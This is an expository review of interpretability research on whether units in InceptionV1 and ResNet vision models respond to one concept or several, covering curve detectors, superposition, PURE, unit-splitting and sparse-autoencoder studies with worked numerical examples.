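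The other 45% is the main uncertainty about the unit's purity. Cammarata and colleagues attribute it to labelling errors and to noisy images that wrongly activate the unit. As evidence, they synthesised images of what had activated the mixed3a units that feed into unit 379, and these often showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. But many of those mixed3a units are curve detectors, so a synthesised image based on them could show a curve even if the photograph did not contain one. Labels from a second person would have been stronger evidence, especially since the only labeller was one of the researchers.

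Artificial curves avoid the labelling problem because their properties are known exactly. The researchers varied the angle and radius, and some drawings raised the unit's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The unit responded to a wide range of radii, and changes in colour or fill had little effect. However, tiny changes in angle or radius sometimes altered the response sharply, so the tuning is less smooth than "curve detector" suggests.

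The researchers also tested whether the unit responds to any shape at the right angle. It responded weakly to straight lines within a narrow range of angles, and to corners with one side aligned with part of the preferred curve. As the researchers rounded the corners, the strongest response increased. The weak responses to lines and corners are therefore to be expected from an imperfect curve detector and do not suggest a second function.

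Similar units occur in four consecutive layers, and their purity at first rises with depth. Curve units in conv2d2 and mixed3a also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. Cammarata and colleagues call these weak responses echoes, and curve units in mixed3b don't have them. In photographs, unit 406 in mixed4a responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle. Its responses at two other angles seem confusing only if it is treated as a detector of upward two-dimensional curves.

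The ten units leave gaps between their preferred angles. Double-curve units fill some of these gaps, and Gorton found that combinations of units represent other curves that no single unit detects. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used groups of directions to describe activations. A single group covered curves at every angle, so they see the individual units as parts of one continuous representation.

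Fel and colleagues then split the group's response into waves that repeat once, twice or three times as a curve turns through a full circle. These accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation, respectively. The second wave has the same value for curves facing opposite ways, and the researchers link it to curve units whose responses repeat every 180 degrees. A unit that responds to two opposite curves may therefore be measuring one property of the angle, even though it seems to combine two features when described as a detector of a single curve.

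### How the network builds a curve detector

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposes studying circuits, or sets of connected units, to find the algorithms a network has learned. In one circuit, a curve detector in mixed3b has positive weights from earlier units that detect lines and curves at matching angles, and negative weights from units that detect opposing curves.

A hypothetical detector for an arch, a curve with its highest point in the middle, receives a weight of +2 from an earlier arch unit and −2 from a unit for bowls, which curve the opposite way. It also receives +1 each from a unit for rising lines on the left and a unit for falling lines on the right. The network adds −2 to the total and replaces negative results with zero. The earlier arch and bowl units have echoes, which are weak responses to each other's shapes.

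| Image | Arch unit | Bowl unit | Rising line, left | Falling line, right | Total before the cut-off at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 10 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 24 |
| Bowl | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −18 |
| Rising line on the left | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

The arch activates the detector strongly, and the single line activates it weakly because the line matches one side of an arch. Without the negative weight, the bowl would give a total of 2 because of the echo in the earlier arch unit. The negative weight cancels this response, which may be how mixed3b loses the echoes found in mixed3a.

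Measurements on unit 379 fit this arrangement. Its totals before the cut-off were lowest for curves more than 45 degrees from its preferred angle. Activations in mixed3a cannot be negative, so an image can push the total below the constant only through negative weights. The actual calculation has an extra step, because curve detectors are concentrated in the part of mixed3b with filters five positions wide, and a smaller layer with its own cut-off at zero comes before these filters. The weights researchers show between mixed3a and mixed3b combine both steps and leave out the first cut-off.

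The earlier units come from similar circuits. Some units in conv2d2 respond to several concentric curves. Cammarata and colleagues believe these units help later units respond to curves of different sizes.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their account by setting the weights of a small network by hand. Its curve units responded to artificial curves much as InceptionV1's do, across a range of angles and radii. This shows that the proposed circuit can produce the main behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the trained units respond only to curves, because they could match the hand-built units on artificial curves and still respond to something else in photographs.

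### Are the early layers clean?

The evidence for curve detectors is much stronger than the evidence for most of the catalogue. The researchers spent months on ten units, or about 1% of the total, but only a few minutes on many others. They also describe some groups as categories of convenience. The number of units in named groups is therefore a poor measure of how many units are pure.

A unit can also fit its group and still respond to more than the group's name suggests. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* lists unit 376 in mixed3b as a detector of object boundaries. Gorton agrees but adds that it prefers boundaries with fur on one side. Such mixtures can be missed when a unit is described only by its group in the catalogue, or by a single label from Network Dissection.

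The 15% of conv2d0 units outside the two main groups are not necessarily mixed. Like the undescribed units in AlexNet's first layer, they cover a small patch (7 by 7 pixels here) with little room for unrelated objects. Specialists sorted 85% of conv2d0 into two groups, whereas raters accepted descriptions for only 59% of AlexNet's first layer. The networks differ, but some of the gap is probably because specialists have terms such as "Gabor filter" for patterns that other people find hard to describe.

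Receptive fields grow with depth, which complicates comparisons with later layers. The widest field in mixed3b is 91 pixels across and covers about a sixth of the image's area. Two modules later, in mixed4b, the widest theoretical field is wider than the whole image. If more of the later units are polysemantic, like the one that responds to cats and cars, their wider fields could be part of the reason.

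There is no equally complete catalogue for the seven later modules, which have 4,752 units in total. An appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows synthesised images for every unit from mixed3a to mixed5b, but does not sort them. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) gives examples from mixed4a to mixed4e of similar features gathering in the same branch, which is one of a module's parallel sets of filters. Such examples can show how some later features are organised, but not what proportion of a layer's units are clean.

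## Units that respond to unrelated things in later layers

Unit 55 in mixed4e, the seventh of InceptionV1's nine modules, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It first appeared in *Feature Visualization* in 2017, and Olah and colleagues made it their main example of a polysemantic unit in 2020. The evidence that it is polysemantic comes from synthesised images and photographs.

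A single synthesised image could easily hide the mixture, so the researchers synthesised several at once with a diversity term. For each image $a$, they computed how strongly every pair of units in a layer responds at the same positions $p$:

$$(G_a)_{i,j} = \sum_p A_i(p)\,A_j(p)$$

They then compared these tables of numbers for every pair of images, using the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two tables are proportional:

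$$C = -\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \cos(G_a, G_b)$$

The program maximises the unit's activation and $C$ together. Each table sums over all positions, so moving a cat's face from left to right would barely change the table. $C$ therefore rises only if the images contain different patterns.

For many units, the varied images still have one thing in common. A simple optimisation for unit 143 in mixed4a suggested the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to the texture of fur. The photographs fitted this explanation and included one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. The images for unit 9 in mixed5a showed several types of ball. For unit 55, however, they showed cats, foxes and cars.

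The diversity term's pressure to differ can add things to the images that the unit does not respond to, such as stray eyes. Photographs of cars also activate unit 55, and no optimisation produced them, so the cars in the optimised images are probably not an artefact.

Olah and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to the eyes and whiskers of a cat, to furry legs and to shiny car fronts, with no subtle feature in common. Headlights look a little like eyes, but if the unit needed only two shiny discs, images optimised to activate it would not be expected to contain whiskers or fur. A cat's legs also have no shiny discs. The argument is convincing against the obvious candidates for a shared property, although it relies on people looking at images. Artificial drawings, like those used to test the curve detectors, could check a proposed shared property more directly.

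A unit can respond to several different-looking things without being polysemantic. Olah and colleagues describe two groups of InceptionV1 units, one that detects dog heads facing left and one that detects dog heads facing right. The two groups inhibit each other over several layers and then both excite a unit that responds to dog heads facing either way. They call such a unit multifaceted.

Polysemantic units make a network's connections hard to interpret. If a unit that responds to five unrelated things connects to another unit that also responds to five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

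### A car detector spread over dog detectors

Olah and colleagues also traced how one mixture arises. A unit in mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that seem mainly to detect other things, especially dogs, rather than keeping a dedicated car detector.

In this circuit, the network had already separated cars from dogs before it mixed them in polysemantic units. Olah and colleagues take this as a sign of superposition. If the network had found cars and dogs hard to separate, any unit for one would also have responded to the other, which could have explained the polysemantic units without superposition.

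An invented example shows how a later layer can still tell cars from dogs. Suppose one unit responds to terriers, another to spaniels and a third to poodles, each with an activation of 10 for its own breed, and a car gives all three an activation of 5. A car detector in the next layer adds the three values, subtracts 12 and replaces a negative result with zero.

| Image | Terrier unit | Spaniel unit | Poodle unit | Car detector |
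|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Terrier and spaniel | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8 |

The network can also detect the terrier without confusing it with a car by subtracting half of each of the other two units' values from the terrier unit's value. This gives 10 for a terrier and 0 for a car, so three units can represent four features. However, the last row shows that two dogs together look like a car, so the scheme works only if the features that share units rarely appear together.

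With more units, a layer can represent far more features than it has units. A space with $n$ dimensions can have only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Each extra feature causes a little interference, which the cut-off at zero can remove if it is small enough.

The car circuit fits this explanation well but does not establish it. Demonstrating superposition would require showing that the layer represents more features than it has units, and Olah and colleagues did not count the features. The car feature could also be spread across several units in a layer that has enough units for all its features. A single circuit also cannot show how often a clean unit is followed by mixed ones. The circuit is still unusually relevant to depth because it shows the same feature in two successive layers,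 and the deeper layer is the more mixed one.

### One look or two meanings

In Network Dissection, one unit responds to horses and dogs, and another responds to white ellipsoids and jets. Both are in the same layer as unit 55, but in a copy of InceptionV1 trained on scenes. Bau and colleagues present them as generalisations, whereas unit 55 responds to a mixture of unrelated things.

These explanations can be tested on other images. A unit that responds to smooth white bodies should also respond to an airship or a white egg, and less to a jet painted in dark colours. A unit that responds to four-legged animals should also respond to a cow or a deer. If a unit responds to a mixture of cats and cars, that gives no basis for predicting its response to a third kind of object. Intermediate images offer another test. A white ellipsoid can change gradually into a jet while remaining a smooth white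 body throughout, so a generalising unit should stay active, but a unit with two separate meanings may stop responding partway through.

Bau and colleagues did not run such tests, and their figure shows only the four images that activate each unit most strongly. "Generalisation" is therefore a reasonable guess for both units. It is a safer guess for the unit that responds to dogs and horses, which share a body plan, than for the one that responds to jets and ellipsoids.

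### Grouping images by what feeds the unit

Looking at the layer below gives a better guess about whether a unit responds to one feature or two. If two kinds of image activate the unit through the same earlier units, they probably share a feature, and if they activate it through different ones, the unit probably combines two. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) based a method on this idea in *PURE* and applied it to the penultimate layer of three ResNets trained on ImageNet. In ResNet-50 this layer has 2,048 units.

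The method starts with the 100 images that activate a unit $k$ most strongly. For each image, it calculates how much each unit $i$ in the layer below contributed to the activation:

$$R_i = A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

Here $A_i$ is the activation of the lower unit, and the derivative is how much $A_k$ would change if $A_i$ rose slightly. A lower unit gets a high score only if it is active and unit $k$ is sensitive to it. Each image has a list of scores, one for each lower unit.

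K-means clustering then sorts the 100 lists into groups. It places a chosen number of centres, assigns each list to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its lists, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Each centre defines a "virtual unit", without any change to the network itself. For a new image, the method calculates the scores again and picks the nearest centre, which indicates which of the unit's meanings produced the response.

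A hypothetical example shows why contributions are more useful than raw activations. Suppose unit $k$ has a weight of 1 from both a fur unit and a unit for right-angled walls, but a weight of 0 from a grass unit.

| Image | Fur | Walls | Grass | Contributions to unit $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 8 | 0 | 15 | 8, 0, 0 |
| Dog indoors | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8, 0, 0 |
| Hedge maze | 0 | 8 | 15 | 0, 8, 0 |

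By raw activations, the picture of the dog on the lawn is closer to the picture of the maze (a distance of 11.3) than to the picture of the other dog (15), because the lawn and maze pictures both contain grass. The grass doesn't affect the contributions, so by that measure the dog on the lawn is closer to the other dog.

*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, 2023) had already separated the meanings of polysemantic units by finding combinations of units for each meaning. Its method groups images by the activations in the unit's own layer, so it too can separate images by content that is irrelevant to the unit. Dreyer and colleagues show a unit for vegetation on the horizon whose photographs also contained aeroplanes or boats, which made the activations differ but had nothing to do with the unit's response.

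### What PURE found in ResNet-50

To measure how mixed a unit is, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each of its 100 images to the part that mattered to the unit. They ran the crops through CLIP, which turns each image into a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. They then split the lists into two groups and subtracted the average distance within groups from the average distance between groups. A large difference suggests that the unit responds to two distinct kinds of image.

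One unit responds to printed letters and orcas, another to badgers and to ketchup and mustard on a hot dog, and a third to hairy dogs and mazes. Other units appear to respond to only one kind of thing, such as chains, seashores or the structure of coral.

Splitting the images into groups made the images within each group much more alike for only a few hundred of the 2,048 units, so Dreyer and colleagues conclude that most units are rather monosemantic. They also show five randomly chosen units and consider two monosemantic and three polysemantic. This sample is far too small to contradict the broader result, since three out of five is compatible with a true polysemantic share anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

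Measured with CLIP, the groups from PURE were more distinct than those from activations in all three ResNets and with two to five groups per unit. They were almost as distinct as groups made from the cropped images with another vision model, DINOv2. So the lower layer contains information about which of a unit's meanings is active. That is good evidence that different earlier units contribute to the different meanings, but k-means always returns the requested number of groups, even for a unit with only one meaning.

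The count of polysemantic units also depends on how CLIP measures similarity. Unit 271 seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dog ears. CLIP puts the windmills and dogs in separate groups, although the unit probably responds to the same feature in both. CLIP also seems to group images by object for a unit that responds to lines spreading out from a centre. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which could make units that respond to abstract features look polysemantic.

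Dreyer and colleagues found that splitting improved the groups less in ResNet-34 than in ResNet-101, which could mean that fewer of ResNet-34's units are polysemantic. ResNet-34 has only 512 units in its penultimate layer, so if a shortage of units were the main cause of mixing, one might expect more mixing there than in ResNet-101's wider layer. However, ResNet-34 may also represent fewer features, and the researchers leave comparisons between architectures to future work.

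### Splitting a unit by rewriting weights

PURE labels a unit's responses without altering the network, so one cannot synthesise an image for a virtual unit in the usual way. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) developed a method that creates real units instead. They studied only the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

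The first step is to find units that matter to two or more of the network's output classes. A unit counts as relevant to a class if it provides more than 3% of the layer's total contribution to that class's score in more than 75% of the class's training images. With 2,048 units, an equal share would be about 0.05%, so only units that contribute far more than an equal share qualify.

A unit that matters to two dog breeds probably detects something that both breeds have. To exclude such units, Hesse and colleagues average the contributions from the layer below for each class and calculate the cosine similarity between the two averages. They call the unit polysemantic if the similarity is below 0.5. They chose this threshold by hand after checking it against WordNet, a database of relationships between words. Almost all the pairs of classes below the threshold had very different meanings.

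Unit 1660 is relevant to both "digital clock" and "cauliflower", and its similarity of 0.47 is just under the limit. To split it, the researchers insert an extra layer with three copies of the unit, each of which keeps only some of the original incoming weights. The first copy drops the inputs that mainly serve cauliflowers, the second drops those that mainly serve clocks, and the third keeps only the inputs that belong to neither. If $a$ is the input for clocks, $b$ the input for cauliflowers and $s$ the rest, then

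$$(s+a) + (s+b) - s = s + a + b$$

The network adds the first two copies and subtracts the third, which restores the original activation. The later layers therefore receive the same values as before, and the classification does not change.

On new images, the first copy responded to clocks about as strongly as the original unit had and barely responded to cauliflowers, while the second did the reverse. The images synthesised for the copies were also clearer, though some cauliflower pattern remained in the one for clocks. Across all units that met the definition, the activation of the copy for the class shown averaged 114% or 125% of the original unit's. The other copy's activation was slightly below zero, and the third's was close to zero.

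Hesse and colleagues do not report how many units in the last layer qualified as polysemantic, and the share would depend heavily on the 3%, 75% and 0.5 thresholds. Their definition would miss a unit that mixes two textures found in many classes, because it requires each meaning to matter to a particular class. They chose the last layer for simplicity and because they suspected its more meaningful concepts would be easier to separate.

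### Clean regions in the space of activations

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) takes a different approach to mixed units in InceptionV1. Its example, unit 233 in inception5a (also called mixed5a), seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles, and perhaps to boats. The paper uses a later version of InceptionV1 with batch normalisation, so its units are not the ones Olah and colleagues studied.

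The researchers examined whether the activations of many units together are clearer in meaning than those of single units. They took the activations in one branch of inception4c at a single image position and grouped similar ones together. Most groups had a single meaning, such as a particular kind of animal. They also used non-negative matrix factorisation to find directions in activation space, which were also mostly monosemantic even where individual units seemed highly polysemantic. A layer can therefore represent something clearly even if its individual units do not. However, the researchers judged the meanings by eye and did not calculate the share of monosemantic directions in each layer.

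Their only layer-by-layer result concerns polytopes. Each unit after a given layer is either on or off, and a polytope is a region of that layer's activations in which none of these later units changes state. Within a polytope, the rest of the network acts as one linear function. To measure the density of polytope boundaries between two images' activations, the researchers counted the later units whose state differed between the images and divided by the distance between the activations.

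Boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, and the difference grew towards the output. It was absent in an untrained network. The study attributes the trend to late features being more informative about an image's class than early ones, since two photographs of dogs may have quite different edges and curves. This is evidence that deeper layers are better organised around categories, but it has no bearing on whether their individual units are more mixed.

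### Are late layers more mixed?

Late layers clearly contain polysemantic units, but it is much less clear that these units are more common there than in early layers, because almost all of these cases come from researchers who looked only at late layers. Unit 55, one of 832 units in its layer, became an example because it was striking. Dreyer and colleagues scored every unit in their chosen layer, which is much better evidence of how common polysemantic units are, but they did not score an earlier layer for comparison.

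*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites three sources for the observation that some units in vision models respond to unrelated concepts: the 2016 work on multifaceted neurons, the study by Mu and Andreas, and the series of articles by Olah's team. The examples in the first two come from fully connected layers and a last convolutional layer. The third also covers early layers, where the team found probable mixtures, such as the double-curve units.

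These early mixtures are also harder to notice, because it is harder to tell whether two patches of coarse texture are related than whether a cat and a car are. Someone who sees both patches may simply write "texture". An early unit that combines a diagonal edge with an unrelated colour contrast could be mistaken for a slightly noisy edge detector. CLIP may have a similar bias because it learned from captions, which usually name objects, so using CLIP instead of human judges does not guarantee a fair comparison between layers.

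There are still reasons to expect more mixing in later layers. One is that early units cover only a small patch of the image. Another comes from the superposition hypothesis, under which sharing a unit between features should cause less interference if they rarely occur together. Some late features, such as the beak and car mirror in Hesse and colleagues' example, rarely occur together, whereas edges and colours occur in nearly every photograph. But interference depends on whether features occur at the same position, and edges at different angles often do not. None of these studies measured how often features coincide in early or late layers.

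The two features that Olah's team followed from layer to layer also changed in selectivity in opposite directions. Mixed4c has a clean car detector, but in the next layer the car feature is spread over dog units. Curve detectors lost their weak responses to opposite curves between mixed3a and mixed3b. A fair comparison would score randomly chosen units from every layer by the same method. Later studies of ResNets come closer to this.

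## Sparse autoencoders applied to early and late layers of InceptionV1

A sparse autoencoder is a small model that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of learned directions, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on both early and late layers of InceptionV1, which allows a rough comparison of the two using the same method. The results are most informative about the early layers, where researchers found mixed units only two layers from the image.

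### How training finds the directions

The method came to vision from work on language models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used it to extract a large number of interpretable features from a language model with a single layer. In a convolutional network, each training example consists of the activations of all of a layer's units at one image position. A layer with 64 units therefore gives a list of 64 numbers, $x$. The autoencoder computes an activation $f_i(x)$ for each learned feature $i$ and then uses these activations to rebuild $x$:

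$$f_i(x)=\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x+c_i), \qquad \hat{x}=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a list of weights, one for each unit. Training adjusts $w_i$, $c_i$, $d_i$ and $b$ to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over many positions. It is the standard one, which *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives in a slightly more general notation:

$$\mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

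The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activity of the features, with weight $\lambda$. The penalty must also account for the length of the directions, because training could otherwise lower it by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

An invented layer with two units, A and B, illustrates the effect of the penalty. A dog activates only A, at 10, a car activates only B, at 10, and a boat activates both at about 7, so both units are polysemantic. An autoencoder with one direction for each unit can reconstruct all three exactly, but it needs two active features for the boat, with a total activity of about 14. With a third direction halfway between A and B, it needs only that feature for the boat, at about 10. Training will therefore tend to find the third direction if boats are common enough. A negative constant $c_i$ can keep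 the boat feature at zero for dogs and cars.

A learned feature is clearer than any unit when the images that activate it share one describable cause, while the images that activate each contributing unit do not. The layer then represents that cause with a combination of units. Training the autoencoder does not make the units themselves any less polysemantic. Such a feature is consistent with the superposition hypothesis but does not prove it, since units can also be polysemantic without superposition.

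### Gorton's study of the first five layers

In 2024 Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the five layers that Olah's team had catalogued. The dictionary, meaning the set of learned directions, was two to eight times as large as the set of units:

| Layer | Units used | Expansion | Learned directions | Penalty weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 2× | 128 | 0.0000001 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 4× | 256 | 0.000005 |
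| conv2d2 | 192 | 4× | 768 | 0.000005 |
| mixed3a, filters of width 3 | 128 | 8× | 1,024 | 0.0000035 |
| mixed3b, filters of width 5 | 96 | 8× | 768 | 0.0000035 |

To save computation, Gorton used only one branch of each of the two modules. In mixed3b, Gorton used the branch that contains most of the curve detectors. Gorton trained each autoencoder on about 5 billion activations, taken from ten positions in each ImageNet training image. Most positions show background and produce weak activations, so Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations. Gorton also compared the software copy of InceptionV1 with the original and corrected small errors in a normalisation step. These errors had significantly changed the model's behaviour. With them corrected, the units are the same ones that Olah's team described.

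To interpret a feature, Gorton synthesised an image for it and looked at photographs drawn at random from ten equal ranges of activation, from zero to the feature's maximum. This is a better check than looking only at the strongest images, because a feature that is selective only near its maximum would respond to other things in the lower ranges. Gorton's five examples, one from each layer, were easy to interpret at every level of activation, while the units that contributed most to them were polysemantic or only vaguely related to the feature.

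Curve detectors allow a more exact test. The ten known units in mixed3b leave gaps between their preferred angles. Gorton drew artificial curves at many angles and radii, as Cammarata and colleagues had done in 2020, and measured each learned feature's response in standard deviations. Some features closely matched the known units. Others responded to curves at angles in the gaps, and several of these are visible in Gorton's polar plot of response strength against curve angle.

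Gorton also used the dictionary to decompose individual units into features. The decoder approximates a unit's activation as a constant plus the sum of each feature's activation times its weight on that unit. The features with the largest weights therefore indicate what the unit responds to.

- Unit 44 in conv2d1 splits into separate features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. One of them, feature 196, responds fairly cleanly to a single brightness gradient.
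- Unit 376 in mixed3b splits into a general boundary detector and a detector for fur boundaries at the same angle.
- Unit 359 in mixed3b, a double-curve unit, splits mainly into three features. Two respond to a single curve each, and the third responds to both curves.

Gorton suspected that the third feature of unit 359, the double-curve feature, was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with heavier sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features rose. A heavier penalty pushes all activations down, so this direct effect cannot explain the rise in the single-curve features.

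These examples contradict the claim that early units each respond to one thing. Unit 44 is the clearest counterexample because it is in the second layer and its receptive field is only 11 pixels wide. That is too small for it to respond to both cats and cars, but it still responds to both edges and colour contrast. Its filter adds the outputs of first-layer units after negative values are set to zero, so two different kinds of patch can each activate it. Unit 376 is weaker evidence, since "boundary, preferably with fur" describes an imprecise response to one kind of thing rather than a mixture of unrelated ones.

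These results don't rule out the weaker claim that early units are usually purer than late ones. Gorton calls the study a very early report and presents the examples as probably representative, but doesn't systematically defend that view. Three examples of mixed units, from layers with 1,056 units in total, are too few to establish how common mixing is.

### Features in the later modules

A later autoencoder, trained on all of mixed3b at once, showed that many features are spread over several branches, which Gorton calls cross-branch superposition. The branch with filters of width 5 held up to about 80% of the weight of some features, mostly curve detectors, and almost none of the weight of others. Gorton had previously assumed that all the units for a feature would belong to the branch whose filters suited it best. The original features remain valid, but an autoencoder trained on one branch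 misses features that depend on units in another.

In preliminary runs on two late modules, features in mixed4e were spread over branches much as they were in mixed3b. In mixed5b, the last module, a small fraction of features were concentrated in the branch with filters of width 5, and most were more widely distributed. A feature's spread across branches does not show whether the units involved are polysemantic. Gorton described further work on mixed5b in a 2024 blog post. According to Bozoukov, this work found interpretable features behind polysemantic units and a circuit from mixed5a to mixed5b. The same method therefore recovers clearer features in both the second layer and the last module.

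In 2025, Bozoukov trained autoencoders on the modules between the early and late layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. Unlike Gorton's, these autoencoders covered whole layers and had 16 directions for every unit (8,192 in mixed4b). They also kept only the 32 largest feature activations at each position and set the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty. Each one was trained on about a billion activations, taken from the ten positions with the strongest activations in each image.

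The study is mainly about branch specialisation, the tendency of similar features to gather in one branch. Here again, features become more specific with depth. In the branch with filters of width 5, mixed4a features responded to complex geometric shapes, and mixed4b features responded to animals in particular poses or positions in the image. Mixed4c had some features for poses and positions and others for animals in general, while features in mixed4d and mixed4e responded to particular species. Colour features in mixed4d relied heavily on a branch with filters of width 1.

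Bozoukov takes it as a sign of specialisation that one animal feature in mixed4c has about 40% of its total norm on units in the branch with filters of width 5, but does not explain how this share was calculated. The branch has 64 of the layer's 512 units, or 12.5%. If the share is a ratio of ordinary vector lengths, a feature spread evenly over the layer would already score $\sqrt{0.125}$, or about 35%. The 40% could therefore mean strong specialisation or almost none, depending on the calculation.

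Bozoukov also traced a circuit through three modules by zeroing the activations most closely related to a feature and looking for the largest change in the next layer. This linked detectors for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b to an animal face detector in mixed4c, and linked that detector to detectors for fluffy white dogs and dogs' legs in mixed4d. Bozoukov describes such findings as examples of cross-layer superposition, in which a feature is spread over units in successive layers. Similar features in neighbouring layers are weak evidence for this, because a network that simply passes information forward will also have them. Stronger evidence would be a feature that neither layer fully represents by itself.

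Gorton and Bozoukov both start from learned features that are easy to interpret and then examine the units behind them, which favours finding polysemantic units at every depth. Neither counts these units by layer. Their results therefore show that polysemantic units are not confined to late layers, but not whether they become more common with depth.

### One family of curves

Sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that each feature is a single direction, which may not hold for curves. A curve's orientation can be any angle from 0 to 360 degrees, and these angles form a circle, which needs at least two dimensions. Gorton's *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) sorted features in mixed3b into families related by rotation and reflection. Curves and lines behaved differently in that analysis, as expected, because a line looks the same after a 180-degree rotation,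 unlike a curve.

In June 2026 Fel and colleagues, a group that includes Cammarata, took this further with block-sparse featurizers. These models arrange the directions in blocks, and limit the number of active blocks without limiting how many directions are active inside each one. The ideal solution minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big\|x-\sum_g z_g D_g\Big\|^2+\lambda\,N(z)$$

where $D_g$ contains the directions of block $g$, $z_g$ is its list of coordinates, and $N(z)$ is the number of blocks with any coordinate other than zero. Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so the version used for curves keeps a fixed number of blocks with the longest $z_g$ and sets the others to zero. The length of $z_g$ indicates how strongly a concept is present, and the coordinates indicate which version of it is present. For the curve block, the length corresponds to "there is a curve here" and the coordinates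 to its angle.

A single 16-dimensional block trained on InceptionV1 stayed active for artificial curves at every angle. Gorton's features instead use a different direction for each range of angles. Fel and colleagues conclude that these features split one continuous family of curves into pieces, as the original units do, and that the large number of curve features is an artefact of the autoencoder that produced them.

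If they are right, "one unit, one concept" is the wrong test even for the best-known early units. Suppose unit 379 gives half its usual response to a curve. The curve could be rotated slightly left or right of the preferred angle, or it could be faint but at exactly that angle. Unit 379's response alone can't distinguish these cases, so later layers have to compare several curve units to recover the angle. Unit 379 passes the test because people can describe its range of angles in a few words, although the concept belongs to the whole group of units. A double-curve unit may measure a real property of the same family and still fail the test.

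Fel and colleagues support the general method with tests on artificial data with a known structure. They built 128 features, half single directions and half curved shapes such as circles and spheres, and added four at a time. The block methods recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each feature, compared with 53% for a sparse autoencoder that could use only as many directions as the feature had dimensions. This shows that sparse autoencoders break up continuous features where such features exist, but it cannot show that InceptionV1 contains them, because the researchers designed the data to match their model.

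They also tested whether noise could explain the second and third waves in the curve block, which repeat every 180 and 120 degrees. They kept the part of the response that repeats once per full circle, replaced the rest with an equal amount of random noise, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third waves then each accounted for about 0.04% of the variation, compared with 18.3% and 12.0% in the real data.

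Noise is therefore a poor explanation, but the test does not rule out a more important alternative, a set of separate detectors that each respond to a narrow range of angles. These would also produce several waves, because a narrow peak cannot be built from one broad wave. The same responses can be described either as ten or more detectors or as one family that varies with angle. The second description is more compact, but proof that the network treats curves this way would have to come from the later layers. One test would be to change the coordinates inside the block and check whether later units respond as they would to a rotated curve.

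Fel and colleagues predict that later layers contain richer families that combine a contour's curvature with its position on an object, but they did not test this in InceptionV1. In the last layer of DINOv3, a transformer rather than a convolutional network, blocks used between two and four dimensions on average. If late features in InceptionV1 are similar, single units will give a fragmented view of them too.

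### Whether any unit would split

The main doubt about the split units is that a sparse autoencoder with a large enough dictionary can split any unit. The decoder has 768 directions for the 96 units that Gorton used in mixed3b. Each direction must have some weight on at least one unit, so if all the directions are in use, each unit contributes to at least eight of them on average, even if every unit is perfectly pure.

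Curves show how the penalty encourages such splits. Suppose that one unit prefers curves at 0 degrees and another prefers curves at 90 degrees, and that a curve at angle $\theta$ gives them activations of $10\cos\theta$ and $10\sin\theta$. A curve at 45 degrees then gives about 7 on both units, exactly like the boat in the earlier example. The autoencoder gains as much from a new direction for an intermediate angle as from a new direction for a new object. The table shows the total feature activity needed to rebuild a curve exactly:

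| Angles of the learned directions | Curve at 45° | Curve at 22.5° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° and 90° | 14.1 | 13.1 |
| 0°, 45° and 90° | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| Every 22.5° | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Each finer division lowers the penalty for some curves, although the gains get smaller. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found this in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* when they trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle. The loss fell slightly as the autoencoders covered the circle with more directions, each active less often. The curve features that fill the gaps in mixed3b may therefore be further slices of one family. These features still show that the layer distinguishes those angles, but they are weak evidence that it contains a separate detector for each.

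The doubt applies less to unit 44, because colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns are different kinds of pattern, not neighbouring values of one property. Its brightness gradients at various angles, however, could be parts of one family. Gorton's features also closely matched several of the known curve units, so a dictionary of this size does not split every unit to the same degree.

Unit 359 is harder to judge. With heavier penalties, the autoencoder can separate the two curves, but a heavier penalty also favors using one direction for each common kind of image. Tests that don't rely on the dictionary would give better evidence. One could test whether the two curves activate the unit through different earlier units, as Dreyer and colleagues did for late units in ResNets, or whether the unit stays active as one curve gradually turns into the other.

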